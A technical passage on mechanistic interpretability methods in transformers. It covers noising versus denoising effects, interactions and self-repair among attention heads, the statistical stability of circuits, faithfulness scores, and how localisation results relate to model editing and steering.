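| Maximum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

The pure effect measured by denoising depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean, so the word "pure" doesn't mean that it is the component's real importance. Swapping the labels turns noising into denoising and vice versa, which changes the pure effect in the maximum example from 1 to 0. Both experiments correctly measure the component's effect, but against different backgrounds.

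### Close prompts and linear computation

The interaction is the amount by which a component's effect changes when the values of the other components change. Suppose the output is m · r, and m and r are both 1 on the contrast prompt and both 2 on the clean prompt. Denoising m raises the output from 1 to 2, and noising it lowers the output from 4 to 2, so the effects are 1 and 2 and the interaction is 1. If the clean values are 1.1 instead, the effects are 0.1 and 0.11, and the interaction is 0.01. The interaction here is the change in m times the change in r, so making both changes ten times smaller makes the interaction a hundred times smaller.

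For a smooth network, the general formula is

interaction = d(m) · H d(r)

where d(m) and d(r) are the changes in the component and its background between the prompts, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region between the four runs. If the later computation is linear, H is zero and the interaction vanishes however far apart the prompts are. This is a different problem from the curvature that makes gradient estimates inaccurate. In the product example, the output is a straight line in m, so attribution patching would predict both effects exactly and they would still disagree.

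To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by each effect and computed the rank correlation between the two lists.

| Task and contrast prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
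| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two Mary and John results for GPT-2 small are the best evidence that the contrast prompt matters, because both use the same model and task. The lowest correlations are harder to interpret, because a rank correlation gives the many heads with almost no effect as much weight as the few important ones. Some of the disagreement may just be heads that hardly matter changing rank.

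A method that works on artificial test models may still fail on trained models, because components in the artificial ones often barely interact. Researchers use Tracr, which converts a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, to check whether their methods find a known circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs.

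### What each ranking misses

In GPT-2 small, the disagreement affects the most important heads in the Mary and John circuit. The table gives average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 prompts. Each contrast prompt has three unrelated names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Pure rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
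| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | Steers name movers away from the wrong name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Lowers the right name's logit | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

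L9H9 and L9H6 both copy the right name to the output, but noising makes L9H9 look minor and L9H6 look harmful because other heads make up for their loss in the clean run.

Denoising misses the heads that steer attention. If a researcher restores L8H6's clean activation in a run with three new names, the head can redirect attention only among those names. The score compares "John" with "Mary", so it hardly changes, because neither name is in the prompt. Noising ranks all nine heads that help detect the repeated name in the top 26, the size of the published circuit, while denoising ranks only one of them, L5H5, that high.

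A whole circuit can also interact with the heads outside it. The logit difference on this task is normally about 3.6. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68, which probably leaves no preference between the names, but ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75, which leaves a preference for the wrong name. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by about 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so these heads help the model in the first case and push it towards the wrong name in the second.

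### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when ablating a component causes later components to change in a way that offsets the loss. Wang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, other heads, called backup heads, copy the right name after the name movers are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs after the removal lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

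McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that was recalling facts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its output alone adds to the answer's logit, with how much the logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, even though it also deprives later layers of information. In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and several late MLP layers that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the cause.

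In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair was larger than the direct effect that was removed, so ablating a useful head raised the correct token's logit.

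#### The share from normalisation

Some of this repair needs no response from any other head or MLP. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If no later component responds, the change in the logit is

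(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and an S 2% larger than S′, this gives 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in length offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, counting negative shares as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

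Two later studies attributed a smaller share of the repair to normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs and 0.32 from heads that normally suppress the predicted name, which leaves about 14% for normalisation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a share of at most 4.5% in the cases they checked. The choice of score probably explains part of the gap. Both studies measured the difference between the logits of competing answers, which is usually much smaller than a single logit, so rescaling it by 2% adds much less.

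The replacement value also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held it fixed, the known backup heads kept about 80% of their measured response and stood out more clearly from other heads, so normalisation doesn't explain most of the backup behaviour in that experiment.

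#### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a backup's compensation is already present in the normal run, rather than switching on after an ablation. Suppose one component adds x to the score and a later one always subtracts 70% of whatever the first adds. The first has a direct effect of x, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3x, because the later component then has nothing to subtract. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, this is self-repair of 0.7x, although the later component follows the same rule in both runs.

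To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the true/false signal. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of later components at each step. Most of the contributions changed linearly, whereas a backup component should do nothing until the signal falls below some threshold. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at two further steps with a typical error of 9% of the range.

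This is good evidence against a sharp switch in these components, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the researchers chose components whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsity. The steps were also close enough together that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

Comparing noising with denoising can help separate the two mechanisms. If a later component always subtracts 0.7x, noising and denoising both give 0.3x and the interaction is zero. If it takes over only when the first component fails, as in the maximum example, the interaction is negative. Self-repair therefore doesn't always make noising and denoising give different results. The large negative interaction of L9H9 suggests that more than a fixed linear opposition is involved.

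Components often oppose each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer just added to the residual stream. The reversal grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. But they didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, which has well-documented backup heads, so the reversal can't explain all self-repair.

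Self-repair may also become weaker as models grow. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models on the Mary and John task after removing heads whose direct contribution was 0.5 logits. The logit difference was then about 0.05 above normal in the 410-million-parameter model, but fell by 0.38 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to release. Holding some of the large model's backups at their normal outputs raised the loss by about 0.30, so they are still useful. These results come from one task, so they don't establish that ablation is generally more reliable in larger models.

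#### Interpreting a small effect

A component's ablation effect can be small because the component is irrelevant or because something else compensates for its loss. Rushing and Nanda think this poses a limited danger for circuit discovery, because compensation is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. A head that loses half its apparent effect may still rank near the top. L9H6 shows that this reasoning can fail badly on a narrow task, and the risk of missing a component is greater near the cut-off.

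A component with a large direct effect but a small ablation effect may be subject to repair, but comparing the two effects can't identify the backup. Suppose the output is the larger of a = 1 and b = 0.9, and a third component c = 0.9 is connected to nothing. In the normal run, b and c have the same activation, a gradient of zero and no ablation effect. After a is removed, ablating b lowers the output from 0.9 to 0, while ablating c still has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no score based only on these measurements from the normal run can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

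### Ablating pairs and groups

The direct way to find such relationships is to ablate components together. For two components A and B, the cross-interaction is

effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A − effect of ablating B

In the maximum example this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and in the minimum example it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The value is positive when each component matters more once the other is gone, as with substitutes, and negative when each matters less, as when one depends on the other. The interaction between a component and its background has the opposite sign, so researchers need to state which quantity they report.

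Ablating two components together can reveal structure that ablating each one alone misses. In the Greater-Than task, an earlier study had described the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small mostly as a chain, with each layer using the output of those before it. In a pure chain, every cross-interaction should be negative, meaning that ablating two layers together lowers the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the second MLP lowered the score by 0.374, ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum, which means that the two layers partly substitute for each other.

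Their tests of the backup heads gave mixed results. Ablating the three name movers raised the noising effect of L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. But three other heads, including L10H10, had about the same effect after the ablation as before, despite their clearly negative interactions. Those interactions must therefore come from some other part of the model. The single-head interaction shows that a head's effect depends on its background, but not which components are responsible.

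These results seem to conflict with the large backup response in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, but the measurements differ. *Conditional Co-Ablation* set the name movers to zero and measured the total direct contribution of eight heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with those from a contrast prompt and measured the full effect of ablating each backup head separately.

Larger groups can have even stronger joint effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating a whole community of heads involved in continuing repeated text does far more damage than the sum of the effects of its parts. Researchers need a continuous score to draw this conclusion, rather than a record of whether the answer changed. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models whose prior knowledge conflicts with what a picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together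 changed some answers, and in 85.5% of these cases no single head could change the answer. The paper treats this as redundancy, but it could happen without any interaction between the heads. If an answer leads by 3 logits and each of the 21 heads independently contributes 0.2 to that lead, removing one head leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all of them reduces the lead by 4.2 logits and changes the answer.

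#### Combining noising and denoising

Researchers can get some of the same information without testing every pair. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe a circuit as a combination of AND gates (all inputs are needed), OR gates (one input is enough) and ADDER gates (contributions add up). Noising finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates. They therefore assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both find it.

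This explains why automated searches that use only noising can return different circuits on different runs. When such a search reaches an OR gate with two inputs, it can drop whichever it tests first, but must then keep the other. Adding denoising recovers both. The classification requires comparable thresholds for the two searches, because a stricter threshold for one can make an ADDER connection look like part of an AND or OR gate. The three gates also can't describe every relationship. For example, L10H7 lowers the right name's logit in the normal model but helps the right name after the name movers are ablated.

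### The cost of larger groups

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10^43 groups of any size. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs. Researchers can test every pair in a small model, but they need a shortcut for larger groups.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a group S that the researcher already considers important. It measures each remaining component's effect in the normal model and again with S removed, then ranks the components by the increase. The change in a component's effect equals the sum of its interactions with every subset of S, so the method captures all of these interactions without measuring each one separately. With three name movers in S and 141 other heads, it takes 284 runs per prompt.

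The result depends on choosing the right S. When the researchers tried other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking no longer found the known backups. The method was also much less precise outside this circuit. The ranking correlated with the measured repair in the right direction in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Shapley values don't need a starting group, and they can divide a score among neurons as well as input features. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used them to divide the accuracy of Inception-v3 among its 17,216 filters, where a filter is a unit that detects the same pattern all over an image. They removed filters in random orders, fixing each one at its mean output, and used two shortcuts:

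- They stopped measuring when so few filters remained that the network no longer worked, since adding one more would make almost no difference.
- They spent further samples only on filters that might or might not belong among the 100 most important.

On a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples per filter from about 100,000 to under 10,000 in most cases. In Inception-v3, removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect, but this is a weak baseline because most filters matter little.

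A Shapley value combines a component's pure effect with its interactions, so it can be the same for substitutes as for components that only work together. With two components, each one's value is its pure effect plus half the interaction. This gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the maximum example, where either component is enough, and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in the minimum example, where both are needed.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) instead estimates the interactions themselves from a sample of group ablations. It found that in deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy. The method takes many runs. The original study used 5,000 evaluations for each group of three layers, according to *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). That paper's own method ignores interactions and used 300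 evaluations to search all 1,024 heads for those needed in mathematics. Removing the five heads it chose hurt accuracy about as much as removing five chosen by *ProxySPEX*. But *ProxySPEX* was limited to 500 evaluations and 96 heads in this comparison, so the result shows that a simple search can find important heads, not that interactions are unimportant.

### Removing interactions or reporting them

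Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that two ways of removing interactions from a score both lose real parts of the Mary and John circuit. A score without interactions is easier to use because it describes each component separately and gives one ranking. One way to get such a score is to use the pure effect alone, but this leaves out eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name. The other is to choose prompts so similar that the interaction almost disappears. Swapping the two names makes noising and denoising agree, but all four induction heads among those nine then drop out of the top 26 under noising, presumably because the repeated name is in the same position in both prompts and these heads pass on nearly the same information.

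They recommend reporting the interaction as a finding in its own right. Researchers who have already done noising need only one more run per component, plus one shared run on the contrast prompt. A large interaction indicates that the component's rank depends on the experiment, and its sign can help researchers decide whether to look for substitutes for the component or for other components it relies on.

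There is a strong case for reporting the interaction, but it needs careful interpretation. It can vary widely between prompts, as the pure effect did for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, where the standard deviation was larger than the average. It also combines a component's relationships with the whole rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs because earlier group ablations had sorted the heads in this circuit by function, and they warn that the signs may be hard to read in a model whose functions are less clearly separated. In an unfamiliar model, the interaction is most useful for choosing which pairs and groups to ablate.

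A head's noising effect already includes any compensation, so it is enough for someone who only plans to disable the head in a working model. Explaining how the model produces the behaviour requires both effects.

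## Testing whether a result holds beyond one run

A perturbation experiment can give a different result the second time even though the model's weights haven't changed. Five things commonly differ between runs:

- The sample of prompts. A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so its average depends on which prompts the researcher happened to use.
- The wording. Prompts from one template may rely on components that a paraphrase doesn't.
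- The contrast prompt. In the Mary and John task, swapping the two names and substituting three new ones led to different rankings of the heads.
- The threshold. A small change in a component's score can move it into or out of a circuit if the score is near the cut-off.
- The random seed. It determines the noise, the masks and the randomly drawn replacements, and it can affect any subspace or constant that the researcher trains.

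Adding prompts from the same source reduces only sampling error. A researcher has to vary the other choices to learn how much they matter.

### An interval for a mean effect

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by treating the prompts at hand as if they were the whole population. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference on eight prompts by 0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 1.2, −0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.5. The procedure is as follows:

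1. Draw eight values from this list at random, allowing repeats, such as 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, −0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7.
2. Compute their mean, which is 0.44 here.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, then discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the means.

The remaining means run from about 0.21 to 0.79, which is the 95% interval. With only eight prompts, the bootstrap interval is too narrow, and the standard formula based on the t distribution gives 0.13 to 0.87. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so estimating this head's effect to within 0.05 would take about 300 prompts.

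The researcher should resample whatever was sampled independently. If 1,000 prompts come from 15 templates, resampling single prompts does not account for the chance that other templates would have given different results, so resampling whole templates is safer. To compare two heads, the researcher should use the same resampled prompts for both and compute a confidence interval for the difference between their effects, because some prompts may raise both.

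The interval is also valid only if the researcher chose the head before seeing the data. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect and each estimate had a standard error of about 0.15, as in this example, the largest estimate would still be around 0.4 by chance, and its interval would exclude zero. Measuring the chosen head again on new prompts avoids this error.

### How much circuits vary

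Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied the bootstrap to the whole process of finding a circuit. They studied the Mary and John task, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task, they resampled the prompts 100 times and used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to search for a circuit with each resampled set.

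They also examined the scores used in such a search. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of ablating each connection on each prompt and compared it with the estimate from plain edge attribution patching. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the size of the mean, was often close to 0.5 for the exact effects and above 1 for the gradient estimates.

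Méloux and colleagues conclude that the gradient adds noise to effects that already vary a great deal. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because the gradient estimates had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was higher because the mean shrank by a larger proportion, which could also happen if the gradient systematically underestimates effects. An average can also be reliable when the coefficient of variation is high. With a coefficient of 1 and 100 independent prompts, the standard error is only 10% of the mean. Much of the instability probably arises in the next step, when a threshold has to separate thousands of connections with similar scores.

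The researchers compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 across the resampled sets. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections. The table shows the average for several cases and the results for newly generated prompts and paraphrases.

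| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |

The gap between the first two columns is odd, because a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a new sample of the same size. For Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary and John task, circuits from resampled prompts also disagreed with the full model's answer 66% of the time, compared with only 15% for circuits from new prompts. The two experiments may therefore have differed in something else, such as the number of prompts, and the low figure of 0.39 comes from circuits that hardly worked.

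The search settings also affected which circuit was found. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two searches for a Greater-Than circuit used different replacement values and different ways of averaging scores. They returned circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only 3 in common, yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often (20% and 19%). A low error is therefore poor evidence that a search has found the only circuit for a task.

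Some connections recur across circuits. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once and collected 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 connections, only 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Readers would learn more from how often each connection appears than from a single circuit. The researchers also tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled sets is above 0.8.

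### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani tested whether the components found for a task are the same from prompt to prompt. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts, and calculated what share of each prompt's selection belonged to this circuit.

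| Unit | Median share, integrated gradients | Median share, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

To find out whether the model needs these components on other prompts of the same task, Li and Subramani ablated each circuit on 200 held-out prompts. They did the same with random components, matching the number of heads and MLP layers, and computed

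(accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If accuracy is normally 90%, and falls to 80% without the random components and 35% without the circuit, the result is 0.5. For heads and MLP layers, the average was 0.56 when integrated gradients selected the circuit, but only 0.11 when RelP did. Ablating the few recurring neurons also did a lot of damage on most tasks, but none on the Mary and John task.

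Circuits of heads and MLP layers are hardly specific to their tasks, unlike circuits of neurons, largely because the circuits for different tasks overlap so much. With integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits that the two selection methods found for the same task overlapped less, with an index of 0.23. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were whole MLP layers and three were heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token, whatever the task.

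Removing the shared components from the comparison didn't generally reveal a task-specific part, except for addition. Ablating the components that only the addition circuit contained removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. Like neurons, features from a sparse autoencoder, tested in one model, were specific to a task but varied from prompt to prompt.

Li and Subramani point out that a model may reuse general-purpose parts for many tasks, in which case the overlap reflects how the model works rather than a fault in the method. But a researcher who has tested only one task can't tell a general-purpose part from one that serves only that task. Larger models than these might also divide tasks among their parts differently.

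### Controls for a claim about a component or circuit

These studies suggest five tests for any claim that particular components produce a behaviour.

| Test | Procedure | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Select components on one set of prompts and measure their effect on another | The selection picked up chance differences |
| Random components | Ablate random sets with the same number and types of component | Any ablation of this size does similar damage |
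| Second replacement value | Repeat the ablation with, for example, means instead of zeros | The inserted value causes much of the effect |
| Restoration as well as removal | Put the components' clean activations into a contrast run | The behaviour also depends on other components |
| Unrelated task | Perform the same ablation on a task that shouldn't need the components | The components support the model's processing in general |

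A single random set of components is a weak control because disabling it may be unusually harmless. If disabling a circuit does more damage than disabling any of 99 random sets, the probability of this happening by chance is 1%. Even then, the comparison can be too easy because most components in a large network hardly matter. A circuit of similar size from another task is a harder control.

A removal result can be correct even if the component fails the restoration test, because components that work only in combination can be necessary without being sufficient. In that case, the claim needs to be narrowed rather than withdrawn. Similarly, a component that fails on the unrelated task may still be essential to the original behaviour.

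### Faithfulness scores

A faithfulness score tests a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. For the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues used the simplest version:

100% × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the full model)

Their circuit scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with several changes that look minor:

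- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. The median was well above 100% when they kept only the connections and token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified.
- Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of a mean, lowered it.
- Ablating the heads outside the circuit at every position, and leaving the circuit's heads intact at every position, also lowered it.
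- Computing the mean from more prompts raised it.
- Prompts in which the repeated name came first had higher scores than prompts in which the right answer did.

The result for connections is troubling because Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is about connections, and in the test that matches it most closely, the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does.

The score also varied from prompt to prompt. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of per cent. The most extreme scores probably come from small denominators, but the wide spread in the middle half means a circuit can match the model on average and still fail to match it on many individual prompts.

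Miller and colleagues used a small artificial transformer to show why no single ablation is correct. At each position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One connection carries information that the model uses only to tell which position it is at. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection doesn't appear to belong to the circuit. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection seem essential.

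An earlier evaluation had counted such connections as part of the true circuit but tested search methods that replace activations with those from other prompts, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit with the same kind of ablation as the search, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly in both of their artificial models. Researchers who choose an ablation are also deciding whether finding the current position is part of the task, even if they don't notice.

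Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, so the published faithfulness scores aren't directly comparable. A faithfulness score should therefore be reported with the type of ablation, the positions ablated, the averaging method and the spread across prompts.

### Using a localisation result to edit a model

Researchers often want to find a component so they can change it. Causal tracing experiments by Meng and colleagues pointed to MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network, and they built ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one such layer. Edits seemed likely to work best where tracing had located the fact.

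Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of them. If p is the probability of the false answer before the edit and q its probability afterwards, the success of the edit is

(q − p) / (1 − p)

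At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, editing success had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing effect. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures exaggerate the case somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. More convincing evidence comes from further experiments with three other editing procedures and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, which is the task closest to causal tracing.

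Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Under their explanation, tracing would show where the model carries the information, which may differ from where an edit can control the answer.

The same gap makes a successful edit poor evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Adding a simple steering vector to 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen by a probe, worked much better than adding one to 16 random heads. But when they optimised the edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well. They then optimised edits for 24 heads one at a time. Five of these heads, none of which had stood out in the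 probe's results, were each enough to match fine-tuning across all the attention layers.

#### Replies and later results

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to editing. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuning the components these methods selected was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They had more success fine-tuning the MLP layers that look up a fact, before other components turn it into an answer. They found these layers with probes for one dataset and path patching for another.

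The two ways of choosing which components to edit differed mainly in harder tests. In one, the researchers edited the model to change which sport it said some athletes play, then retrained it on the true answers for half of these athletes and tested it on the rest. The model recovered up to 63% of the original answers when the edit had targeted components chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% when it had targeted the lookup layers. Localisation can therefore help with editing, but researchers have to locate the stage they want to change.

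Later studies also find that the best place to intervene depends on the method. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried ROME-style edits at every layer. For biographical facts in GPT-2 XL, edit accuracy was 0.69 at the layer chosen by causal tracing, 0.83 at the best single layer, and 0.89 at the best layer for each fact. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They found that the best layers for editing overlapped with those found by tracing but weren't the same. They chose their layers by testing edits directly.

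*Behemoth* (2026), which uses models trained on artificial facts, reports that patching identified the first MLP layer. ROME worked best in that layer, but fine-tuning worked best in the last layers. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, in music-generating models, restricting changes to the layers found by patching improved some kinds of activation steering. With the same restriction, a method that changes the weights did 21–25% worse on one overall measure.

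Steering a language model can work best where patching has little effect. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) compares how often patching each layer changes the answer with how well steering at that layer works on new examples. The rank correlations were −0.67, −0.82 and −0.98 in three models and zero in the fourth. Steering often succeeded in early layers, where patching changed almost no answers. A vector added early can influence every later layer, so steering can succeed there even if the answer has not yet been computed.

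Ordinary training leaves no record of where a model stores a fact, so it is hard to tell which localisation methods are right. Comparing methods with one another shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing which weights will store certain information before the model learns it, so researchers can compare an unlearning method's changes with a known location.

For an ordinary model, a tracing or patching result is best used to suggest places to intervene. Someone who wants to edit or steer the model should apply the intended method at those places, at several other layers and at some random places, then compare the results on a validation set. If the edit is meant to remove knowledge, the comparison should include paraphrased questions and an attempt to retrain the model, since an edit can suppress an answer in one format without removing the information.
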